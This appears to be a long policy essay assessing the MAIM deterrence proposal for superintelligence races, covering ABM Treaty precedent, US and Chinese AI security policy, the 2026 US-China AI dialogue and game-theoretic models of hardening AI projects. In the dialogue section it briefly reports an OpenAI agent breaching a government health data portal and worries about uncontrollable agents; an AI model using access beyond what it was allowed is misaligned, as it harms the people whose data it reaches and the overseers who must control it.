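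States do attack data centres in war. TechRadar mentions in passing that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and knocked some American military capabilities offline. If so, the attack shows that data centres are vulnerable and that a government may be willing to hit them. It does not show that Iran was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests a simpler motive, that adversaries may see attacking data centres as a way to hurt their rivals.

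The lack of public threats is weak evidence about what states are doing in secret. Good covert sabotage would look like a technical fault, and a company that discovered it might say nothing. Governments can also deliver threats privately, or they may not feel threatened enough yet to make any. Earlier in 2026, Mazarr wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to think in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

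The companies' behaviour is more informative, because a deterrent has to change what the racing side does. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company that feared foreign sabotage would have little reason to publish its target date. OpenAI did pause some work in 2026, but that followed incidents involving its own models.

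Many frontier projects are already exposed, largely through neglect, and exposure alone has not stopped the race. This does not prove that deterrence would fail later, when a recursion was closer and governments were more alarmed. For deterrence to work, though, governments would also have to believe that a rival's project threatened their survival, and the rival would have to know that they were prepared to act.

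## Whether national security establishments would accept it

Even if mutual exposure would restrain a race, each government would have to approve it, and critics doubt that defence ministries and intelligence agencies would agree. These institutions exist largely to keep adversaries away from strategic assets, and the policy would require them to leave what may be the most important one within an adversary's reach.

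Wildeford and Delaney warn that political opponents could, fairly or not, portray a president who negotiated under the threat of sabotage as weak and giving in to blackmail. They think this could stop the United States from reaching a settlement that was in its interest. They also think anti-war feeling might push it into a settlement it should refuse.

Leaders might reject exposure even if it made their country safer, because they would almost certainly be blamed for a theft and could never prove that the policy had prevented a war. Suppose, for illustration, that exposure cuts the yearly risk of war from 2% to 1% but raises the yearly risk of a publicly known theft from 10% to 40%. Over a president's four-year term, the risk of war falls from about 8% to 4%, while the chance of at least one such theft rises from about 34% to 87%.

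### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar bargain in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by agreeing to remain vulnerable to each other's nuclear missiles.

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on interceptors to shoot down incoming warheads. American planners came to doubt that a defence of the whole country was worth building, because the Soviet Union could add warheads more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors. They also worried that, in a crisis, a country that trusted its defence might strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and rely on its interceptors to stop the few that were left.

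Soviet leaders at first rejected the idea of limiting missile defences. When President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, raised it with Premier Alexei Kosygin at a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Kosygin was indignant. He thought that defence was moral and that offensive weapons were the ones to limit. A security official today might react similarly if told to leave an AI laboratory open to foreign spies.

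Within five years the Soviet position had reversed. In 1969 Safeguard, an American missile defence system, survived in the Senate by a single vote. Soviet negotiators had good reason to fear American technology, and they became keener to limit defences than offensive missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972.

The treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. Neither country could build a nationwide defence or develop interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Both also promised not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance or hide anything the treaty covered from them.

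The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, which counts against the view that accepting vulnerability ends political careers. But Nixon's reputation as a hard-line anti-communist made it difficult to call him weak, and few people wanted the defenses he was giving up. Residents near several American cities had protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes, and many scientists doubted that the system would work. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months.

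The treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Proponents of MAIM could reasonably regard thirty years as a success, since Hendrycks and Khoja want their standoff to hold only "for some years". But the United States withdrew because it had decided that accepting vulnerability to one great power left it too vulnerable to others, which is close to the objection about thieves.

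### What the treaty left protected

The biggest difference between the ABM Treaty and MAIM is that the treaty left cities open to retaliation, while MAIM leaves the AI projects themselves exposed. The treaty did not make nuclear weapons easier to steal or destroy. Both countries kept guarding their warheads, hardening their missile silos, and hiding submarines at sea. The treaty even allowed each country to protect a missile field with interceptors.

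Nuclear stability depended on protecting missiles from attack, because leaders whose missiles could survive an attack had no need to fire early. Leaving AI laboratories open to a rival would be like letting Soviet saboteurs into American missile bases, and no treaty required anything like that.

An AI laboratory without good security can also lose research ideas every week, in peacetime, to the country it is competing with. The ABM Treaty caused no such loss, because leaving an American city without interceptors did harm only if war came.

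Arms control offers a better precedent for agreeing to be watched. Under the START treaty, which the superpowers signed in 1991, inspectors from each side visited the other's missile bases and counted warheads beneath covers that hid their design. Security officials accepted this because the inspectors came by appointment, saw only what the treaty required and could not disable anything. These visits are a fairly close model for the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues hope AI systems could one day carry out, but a poor one for leaving networks open to spies and saboteurs.

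Governments that agree to let others observe them can later withdraw. Hendrycks has compared keeping AI projects visible to the Open Skies Treaty, but the United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia left a year later.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply more generally that they compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction only to help explain it, and that their argument is based on the features of AI itself. This is a fair defence of the logic, since whether sabotage deters doesn't depend on what happened in 1972. But the precedent was also meant to show that governments can accept this kind of vulnerability, and for that purpose the difference is serious. In the 1972 treaty, two governments agreed not to build an expensive shield for their cities, which doesn't show that either would have agreed to leave its main strategic asset unprotected.

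A promise not to put large data centres underground would be the part of MAIM most like the treaty. States would give up a costly and technically doubtful form of protection, and satellites could probably check compliance. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this kind of fortification unwise anyway, but they still want formal understandings on it because even a rumour of it could alarm a rival.

### Golden Dome and present attitudes

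For two decades after leaving the ABM Treaty, the United States said its missile defences were meant to stop accidental launches and attacks by states such as North Korea. It relied on retaliation to deter Russia and China. That policy resembled MAIM's middle standard for AI security, since it tried to protect against dangerous smaller actors while accepting vulnerability to great powers.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile shield against any foreign aerial attack on the American homeland. His order criticised the earlier policy for only trying to stay ahead of rogue states. He later named the programme Golden Dome and in May put its cost at $175 billion. Congress provided about $25 billion that summer. China and Russia jointly condemned the plan as deeply destabilising, roughly as proponents of MAIM would predict when a great power tries to escape mutual vulnerability.

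Golden Dome is strong evidence about current attitudes, though it may never work as Trump described it. The administration faced a familiar argument for staying vulnerable to great powers, backed by fifty years of scholarship, and chose instead to spend enormous sums on reducing that vulnerability. The order also covers critical infrastructure, and a working shield would protect large data centres from missiles without their owners having to fortify them.

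### American policy on AI security

The Biden and Trump administrations have both told their agencies to help protect AI developers. In a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, President Joe Biden made foreign operations against the American AI sector a top intelligence priority and told agencies to give developers timely warnings. Trump reversed much of Biden's AI policy but kept this part. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for defence, intelligence and other agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats, and for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work that could resist attacks by the most capable states.

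Congress has also moved towards securing advanced AI. In June 2025 members of both parties on the House committee on competition with China introduced a bill that would require the National Security Agency to write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft by sophisticated adversaries. That December's defence authorisation act required the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, including physical security and protection against insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. They think such a project would provoke China, but the recommendation suggests that leaving AI projects unhardened would not come naturally to people in Washington.

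Inglis, who was the first US national cyber director, and Heiding go further in *America's Endangered AI*, proposing binding rules modelled partly on nuclear security. The MAIM proposal also draws on the nuclear age, but its comparison is with the defence of cities, while theirs is with the protection of the weapons.

Most of these measures, however, offer help, set conditions for government contracts or ask for plans. In March 2026 Heiding and Inglis described the existing cyber strategy as mostly a blueprint. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights but lets them choose the level of security. The United States has therefore chosen to move toward hardening but has not yet made private laboratories pay for it.

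The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, comes closer to the middle standard. Developers who sign have to specify which attackers they intend to stop. The code names insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the developer should expect. This shows that a public authority can write security rules without demanding protection against every great power, though not that it wants those powers to get in.

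### China's protection of its researchers and companies

China's policy is harder to document because much of what outsiders know comes from press reports. In February 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. The next month, *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek staff could not travel freely because its parent company was holding their passports.

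Travel restrictions suggest that Chinese officials regard researchers as national assets and worry about what a rival could learn from them, although the restrictions don't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a network. A government with that worry would have to be persuaded that it benefits from letting a rival learn more.

Chinese leaders have a further reason for suspicion, because the United States is still tightening restrictions on Chinese access to computing power. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Officials in Beijing might well see an American request to leave Chinese projects unhardened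 as another attempt to hold China back.

### What the companies plan to do

Private companies own most frontier AI projects in the United States, so the government would also need their cooperation to leave them unhardened. The companies have commercial reasons to protect their work, and some have published plans to increase protection as their models become more capable.

The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security of roughly SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of a research team. The second threshold is close to the intelligence recursion that MAIM's proponents most want to deter. A company that followed the recommendation would shut out routine state operations just when the proponents think a rival most needs to see what the company is doing.

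Companies might not meet their own recommendations, and Google says the whole industry should adopt these levels. But a government that wanted AI projects to remain exposed would have to actively discourage companies from making improvements that they, their investors and many of their customers want. Proponents could try to avoid this conflict by setting the limit at SL5, as Delaney suggests, since few companies plan to reach it soon.

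### Belief in a decisive lead

Proponents expect officials to become more receptive as they come to understand what superintelligence could do, but the same understanding might make them less willing to leave their own projects exposed.

RAND has studied how people with policy experience might react, in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Participants receive a scenario in which an AI development has caused an acute crisis for American national or economic security, and they discuss it with someone playing the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one scenario, "Two Moonshots", in which a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage led to more aggressive advice.

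The result of the exercise counts against the forecast that officials will come to accept leaving their AI projects exposed, although an exercise cannot predict what a real president would do, and participants know that nobody will die if they are wrong. MAIM depends on governments believing that a lead in AI could be decisive, because otherwise they would have no reason to sabotage rival projects. But officials who believe this also have a strong reason to want the lead for their own country and to protect it.

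Hendrycks and colleagues argue that mutual restraint under a voluntary moratorium is implausible because militaries want the hazardous capabilities it would forbid. Similar reasoning applies to leaving projects unhardened, since militaries also want secure laboratories. Proponents can answer that their policy, unlike a moratorium, is backed by a threat of force. A state that began to fortify its project would risk sabotage before it finished. On this view, security establishments could dislike leaving their projects exposed and still accept it if they concluded that fortifying them was too dangerous.

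That answer works best for construction that a rival can see, such as a large underground data centre. Khoja accepts in his comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay that some other conditions need both sides to agree. Satellites cannot detect better passwords, stricter staff vetting or a cut in the number of people with access to the weights. A government also seems unlikely to threaten an attack because a foreign company had improved its cybersecurity.

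### Data centres in the war with Iran

The war that began with American strikes on Iran in February 2026 tested how governments see attacks on data centres. In early March Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. TechRadar describes the weapons as missiles.

The attacks hit commercial cloud sites with no evident part in a race for superintelligence, but they caused outages and showed that data centres are vulnerable in practice.

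Former officials reacted by asking for more protection. *America's Endangered AI* appeared on 10 March, during the fighting. In it, Heiding and Inglis cite a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that more than 60 Iranian-aligned cyber groups had mobilised, many of them using AI tools. They expected cyberattacks on American data centres, cloud providers and financial networks, and concluded that Washington had to strengthen its defences quickly. No government appears to have concluded that data centres should stay easy to hit because their vulnerability keeps rivals calm.

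Iran is relevant even though MAIM would have the United States remain exposed to China, whose leaders have a great deal to lose, and not to Iran. An above-ground building is equally open to anyone with a suitable drone or missile. A host government that has just lost part of its banking system to such an attack will probably want air defences around the next site, and those defences would also make the site harder for a great power to attack.

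### The dialogue between the United States and China

If the US or Chinese government were ready to discuss keeping AI projects vulnerable, their talks on AI would be an obvious place to do it. Officials held the first of these in September 2026 during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led them.

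At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

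Neither statement mentions the security of AI projects. The topics Bessent has suggested for the talks do not include limits on hardening. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* adds ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command.

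Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting includes that understanding. The two governments scheduled the next formal round of talks for 27 November.

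Officials could have discussed hardening in private, but this is unlikely because economic officials have led the talks, within a structure built for trade disputes. A promise to leave laboratories open to foreign intelligence services would need the consent of defence and intelligence agencies. The two leaders have also not yet put in writing even the widely accepted principle that humans should control military decisions.

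In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests that September's limited agreements may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can bear. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues does not require a full treaty, but an understanding not to fortify data centres would still be a form of arms control.

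The incident channel could still make a standoff safer. If one country's AI agent broke into the other's sensitive infrastructure, a quick message might persuade the other government that nobody had ordered an attack. This matters more after the July break-in at Hugging Face and Australia's statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be likely to trigger a notification. Both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other.

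The channel is harder to reconcile with covert sabotage. A state that had secretly spoiled a rival's training run would have to decide whether to lie through a channel meant to build trust, for instance by blaming an escaped agent. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model would count as an incident. If it did, the two governments would be treating theft as an emergency to explain, whereas under MAIM it is on a ladder of acts that rivals should expect.

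### Who would support exposure at home

American politics has vocal supporters and opponents of racing to superintelligence, but leaving laboratories exposed to sabotage suits neither group. VOA reports that Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and exposure to Chinese sabotage would give a foreign government a way to do that. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Politicians who share her aims can pursue them through legislation instead of relying on foreign sabotage.

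Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM paper with two others, is now Meta's chief AI officer. In an essay published on 22 November, he warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and urged researchers to leave the "default path". In the passages VOA quotes, he calls for technology that gives people more autonomy and does not mention keeping rival projects vulnerable. A few quoted lines are not enough to show that he has changed his mind. Although he had co-written the policy, his public warning did not bring it into the political debate that followed.

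### Tolerating a weakness and endorsing it

The proponents' most persuasive reply is that governments already tolerate vulnerable AI projects. Frontier laboratories still lack the security to stop a determined great power, yet governments have let them build increasingly capable models. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take time and effort that its owner could have spent on competing. A government that fears falling behind may keep postponing that work.

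This shows that a security establishment can tolerate a weakness, but not that it would endorse one. The difference affects how well the standoff would work.

| What the government does | Political difficulty | What a rival can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Lets companies choose their own security | Low until a serious theft becomes public | Exposure today, with no assurance about next year |
| Declines to pay for underground data centres | Low, because few people want to pay for them | Large sites stay open to missiles unless policy changes |
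| Promises a rival not to fortify large data centres | High, but similar to the ABM Treaty | A commitment that satellites could partly check |
| Tells companies to stay below a set level of network security | Very high, because the government would share the blame for any theft | Continued access for spies, if the companies obey |

Tolerating weak security has a great political advantage because no official has to defend it or sign a document saying that China should be able to enter an American laboratory. But without a stated policy, a rival gets little reassurance. It cannot tell whether the owner of a badly protected laboratory has accepted mutual vulnerability or has not yet bought better security, and one high-profile theft could lead to a crash programme of hardening within months.

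Norms might change, as Hendrycks and Khoja predict. Kosygin's government reversed its position on missile defence in five years. But the change they describe is mainly in how governments would see attacks on others. They expect states to find it easy to justify disrupting a rival's bid for dominance, both to diplomats and to their own citizens. Accepting that the rival may do the same to one's own companies is a separate change, and the American record since 2024 contains almost no support for it, though it contains some for the first.

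A government might agree to leave its data centres above ground if its rival did the same and both allowed inspections. Trump and Xi have shown that they can trade concessions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their earlier meetings in 2026 produced a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs. It also quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thinks the two sides may prefer to begin with an easier subject such as agricultural trade, because AI and chip controls are much more contentious.

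An agreement about buildings therefore looks conceivable, though nobody appears to be negotiating one. Agreeing to keep networks open to spies would be much harder, because each government would have to admit to its citizens that it was helping a rival's intelligence service, and each would have an incentive to cheat by quietly improving its security. For now, the most realistic form of exposure is the one that already exists, in which laboratories remain vulnerable because fixing them is expensive and officials keep saying they intend to do it but have not.

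## Whether the first state to harden wins

If two governments agreed to leave their AI projects exposed, each could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. A state that hardened its project while its rival's stayed open would protect its own work and could still spy on and sabotage the rival's. Delaney warns that without reliable verification each side will feel pressure to defect first, and that some country may attempt a secret breakout to superintelligence. Someone can agree that mutual exposure is good for both sides and still object that it wouldn't last.

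### The hardening game

A game with two players and invented payoffs makes the temptation easier to see. Higher numbers are better.

| | B stays exposed | B hardens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays exposed** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A hardens** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Hardening raises A's payoff from 3 to 4 if B stays exposed, and from 0 to 1 if B hardens. A therefore does better by hardening whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both harden and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed exposed.

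The payoff of 1 for two hardened projects reflects the proponents' view that a race between protected projects makes panic and war more likely. Mazarr would put it much higher, because he thinks rivals are safest when neither can gain by striking first. If two hardened projects were worth 3 or more to each side, both states would still harden, but neither would be worse off. The objection is therefore most serious for people who accept the case for exposure.

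Formal models of the race have similar results, though they are mostly about other choices. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Their economies would grow most if both cooperated, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then added "wonder weapons" that follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds of play and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition made the competition worse, even repeated play, which often helps cooperation because players can punish a cheat in the next round. Cooperation became possible only when he included dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

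Root's result bears on the objection indirectly, because it concerns the choice to sabotage rather than the choice to harden. If states are likely to end up sabotaging each other, each has a reason to protect itself. A RAND model is less relevant, because its players decide whether to accelerate AGI development.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to increase the risk of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. A state that understood this would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted its rival to do the same.

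The hardening game changes in the same way if a state that hardens alone gets 2 instead of 4. Let q be the chance that B hardens. A then expects 3(1 − q) from staying exposed and 2 − q from hardening, so it prefers exposure when q is below one half. Mutual exposure could last without any threat of punishment, but a believable rumour that B was hardening could end it.

Their argument applies poorly here because a state can harden without racing, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend. A state that followed their advice would avoid many of the dangers that make racing unattractive, so its payoff from hardening alone might well stay above 3.

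### How likely punishment has to be

The proponents' answer is that B would not sit still. Suppose B detects and disables A's hardening effort with probability p, leaving A with −2. A now expects

4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p

from trying to harden, against 3 from staying exposed. Exposure holds only if 4 − 6p is less than 3, which means that p has to be more than one in six.

How easy that condition is to meet depends on how much A expects to gain from hardening alone. If that payoff is T and the other numbers stay the same, p must exceed (T − 3) / (T + 2).

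| Payoff from hardening alone | Chance of punishment needed to keep A exposed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 17% |
| 10 | 58% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 95% |

Someone who shares the proponents' view of superintelligence should use one of the lower rows, where B would have to stop nearly every attempt. Proponents can reply that the penalty for failure would also be larger, since a state caught breaking out might face war. With a payoff of 10 for success and −40 for failure, the threshold falls back to 14%. The threshold therefore depends on how large the prize is relative to the penalty, and the penalty grows only if B is willing to impose it.

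B also has to prefer striking to being left behind, which gives it a payoff of 0 in the game. If retaliation for attacking A's project would leave B at −1, B would do better to accept its position. A can work this out in advance, so p falls to zero and hardening again brings A the full 4. Threatening an attack doesn't help B if A can see that B would lose more by attacking than by giving way.

One of the main disagreements about AI and war is how bad it would be for a state to be left behind. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could mean the end of the state's independence, in which case almost any strike would be better than falling behind. James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a nuclear power or coerce it very far, because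 the weaker state could still threaten to use its nuclear weapons.

If Fearon is right and both governments know it, B has little reason to strike, but A has little to gain by hardening first. The worst combination is for A to think a lead would be decisive while B thinks it could live with being behind. A would then be strongly tempted to break out and would not fear punishment. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

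### How long a head start has to last

B can also respond to A's hardening by hardening its own project. Both then get 1, and A has gained only a head start, so A wins only if somebody reaches superintelligence while B is still exposed.

Suppose state A hardens first, and let h be the chance that it wins before its rival hardens too. If A values winning at 4, neither state hardening at 3 and both hardening at 1, its expected value from hardening is 4h + (1 − h), or 1 + 3h, ignoring the risk of a strike. This is better than 3 only if h is more than two in three. A state that hardened ten years before superintelligence was possible would probably provoke its rival into copying it, leaving both worse off, but one that hardened just before starting an intelligence recursion might need a head start of only months.

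The temptation to break out therefore increases as a recursion approaches, which is also when Google DeepMind's framework recommends stronger security.

### Whether a rival could act in time

To punish a breakout, B has to detect it, decide to act and succeed, all before A's protection is complete. If B had a 60% chance of managing each step, given the ones before it, p would be only about 22%. At 50% for each step, p would be 12.5%, too low even for the easiest version of the game.

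Underground construction gives B the most time. Hendrycks and colleagues give no source for their estimate that it takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction. If they are right and an ordinary site takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten. The US military took about five years in the 1960s to dig and equip its command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, which needed far less power and cooling than a frontier data centre. That one case supports an estimate of several years but is little help in checking the ratio. Tunnelling on this scale also produces large amounts of rock and needs roads and power lines, all of which satellites can see.

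The history of attacks on nuclear programmes suggests that a government can detect a site early and still take a long time to decide how to respond. In March 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside a secret Syrian reactor, and bombed it that September. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Nobody bombed it during construction, and the United States attacked it only in June 2025. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in October 1964, but held back.

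Syria, Iran and the China of 1964 had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so they were safer targets than either the United States or China would be today. But a government that expected superintelligence within a few years might feel more urgency than the governments that considered attacking them did. In the "Two Moonshots" exercises of Predd and colleagues, the more aggressive advice would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. A six-year underground project would at least leave time for those procedures.

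Network security is much less visible from outside. Spies already inside the network would notice when they lost access, but by then the improvement would already have worked, and they might not know whether the company had adopted a new policy or merely updated its software.

The highest level of security, SL5, would be harder to hide, because foreign governments would soon hear if a company dismissed its foreign researchers or moved its remaining staff to isolated sites. The industry task force working towards SL5 hopes to make it available within three years, which is shorter than the estimate for building underground but still long enough for a watchful rival to react.

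AI could reduce the time needed to harden a project. A commenter on Delaney's essay suggested that once AI agents do all of a laboratory's programming, they might be able to prove that its whole codebase was secure. The laboratory might also need no human workers, which would deprive foreign intelligence services of their best sources. The commenter thought China might then give up sabotage and speed up its own project. If AI can secure a laboratory in this way, recursive self-improvement could produce both powerful AI and the means of protecting it, leaving a rival very little time to act between the two.

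Dispersing a project could also look like ordinary business. Companies build data centres in many places for commercial reasons, and Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several of them. A rival could count the sites but might not know which were working together. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively. He also thinks making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be a serious physical and political problem, partly because several private companies own most of it. The United States might therefore become less vulnerable simply because its industry grew.

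Cheaper training would make projects easier to disperse and conceal. The same commenter estimated that efficiency improves about threefold each year, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. The arithmetic is right, but the forecast depends on the trend continuing and on an older frontier model being enough to start a recursion. If a breakout required the world's largest computer, hiding that computer would still be very difficult.

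A government can announce a threat of massive retaliation in an afternoon, and its rival has nothing to disable and can only decide whether to believe the threat. Mueller thinks such threats may cost less than physical defences, especially for a country that already pays for a large military. But he also thinks some attacks would certainly be too small or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, and that a state confident of remaining anonymous may be very hard to deter with such threats.

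| Kind of hardening | Likely time | Main cost | What a rival could notice | Chance to stop it before completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground data centre | Perhaps six to ten years | Several hundred billion dollars, by the MAIM authors' estimate | Tunnelling, power lines and cooling equipment | Good, if the rival is willing to attack |
| Network and staff security | Months for small gains, perhaps three years or more for SL5 | Slower research and lost staff | Failed intrusions, dismissals and moves to isolated sites | Poor for small gains, better for SL5 |
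| Dispersed training | Months to years, with much of the construction already planned | Less efficient computing and duplicated equipment | New sites, but not necessarily their purpose | Poor, because no single site is essential |
| Concealment | Almost immediate for progress at a known site, years for a secret site | Less cooperation and openness | Unexplained silence, or power use at an undeclared site | Poor if the rival has lost its sources |
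| Threat of retaliation | Immediate | Loss of credibility, or war, if a rival tests it | The threat itself | None |

Threats and network security would work especially well together, because threats are most believable against open attacks and better security protects against covert ones. A state that combined the two could prevent much of what is on the escalation ladder without building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an understanding that states will not fortify large data centres, but this would restrict only the slowest and most visible route to a breakout.

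### Whether hardening would defeat itself

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes resources from research, and Delaney adds that the delay might give China time to catch up with the United States.

The loss could be large compared with the current lead. Suppose American developers work at 90% of their normal speed for three years while they improve their security, and Chinese developers do not slow down. The Americans would lose 3.6 months of progress, which would cut a six-month lead to 2.4 months.

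But better security may also slow the follower by cutting off stolen ideas. If Chinese progress also fell to 90% of its normal speed, the lead would stay at six months. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how much the follower gains from theft, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a good estimate of that.

Partial hardening may also not be worth the effort. Mueller points out that an AI industry has many weak points and that an attacker can choose any the defender has left open. A state with excellent network security and a buried data centre would still need a supply of advanced chips, which a rival might cut off. Hardening alone has a payoff of 4 only if it covers everything the project needs to finish the race. A state that already had enough chips for a recursion would be in a much better position than one still waiting for deliveries.

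The proponents also think that hardening would reveal a state's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that ignored demands for transparency, rejected negotiations and hardened its project despite several warnings would have confirmed its "belligerent intentions", and that other states could justifiably consider stronger action. That seems right for a state that does all of these things, but hardening is weaker evidence of belligerence if the state keeps talking and admits some inspectors. Mueller observes that most measures for protecting an AI industry provide little offensive power, so a defender can say with some justification that they threaten nobody. Under MAIM, however, even a purely defensive measure can alarm a rival, because it removes the rival's means of stopping a breakout.

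The remaining reply is that an attacker could strike while the hardening was under way. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument about underground data centres, but it has little force against changes that a company can complete in a few weeks.

### Hardening gradually to keep out thieves

All three replies are weakest against a state that hardens gradually and says it is protecting its models from criminals and terrorists. Proponents of MAIM want states to provide this protection. A developer working toward SL5 first does everything a developer aiming for SL3 would do, so for a long time a rival would have no way to tell the two apart.

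The state might even be sincere, since a developer could reach SL4 just by keeping pace with better-equipped criminals, but its rival would still lose access. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describe a similar difficulty with limiting military AI, because states can easily disguise it as civilian work. Checking would require inspections intrusive enough to reveal military and industrial secrets.

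Gradual hardening spreads the cost over many years, and the developer would have to pay some of it anyway to keep out thieves. It also gives a rival no obvious moment to strike. Adding security measures one at a time is a form of salami slicing, which also makes a recursion hard to deter.

Small risks can still add up. If a state hardens in ten steps and each has an independent 2% chance of provoking a successful attack, the total risk is about 18%, just above the threshold in the original game. At 1% per step, the total is under 10%. A careful state could keep the risk low by watching for warnings and pausing when its rival objected. It would rarely suffer the full penalty of −2, because it could stop after a small act of sabotage.

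Proponents can partly answer this objection by proposing a fixed limit. If both governments agreed not to go beyond SL4, as Delaney's advice implies, they could improve security against thieves without arguing about the purpose of every step. Inspectors could look for the large changes that SL5 would require, such as isolated sites and very small groups of staff with access. But experts disagree about what the highest levels require, so the two governments might struggle to agree on where SL4 ends.

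Slow hardening also gives the other side time to copy it, which makes a clear winner less likely. Each government could improve its security a little, notice that its spies were learning less about the rival, and conclude that it should keep going. Both would then reach the outcome worth 1, even though neither had planned a breakout.

### Unequal stakes

The original game gives both states the same payoffs, but the leader in AI has more to lose from exposure. It has better ideas and models for others to steal, and sabotage could take away its chance at dominance. Suppose mutual exposure is worth only 2 to the leader, while hardening alone is still worth 4. The follower would then have to stop a breakout more than a third of the time to keep the leader exposed.

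The follower gains less than the leader by hardening alone, because its project is weaker. If mutual exposure is worth 3 to the follower and hardening alone 3.5, the leader has to stop only about one attempt to harden in eleven. Enforcement is therefore harder for the follower. Jason Ross Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to watch than Chinese ones. If he is right, that would make enforcement easier for China, as long as the laboratories stayed that way.

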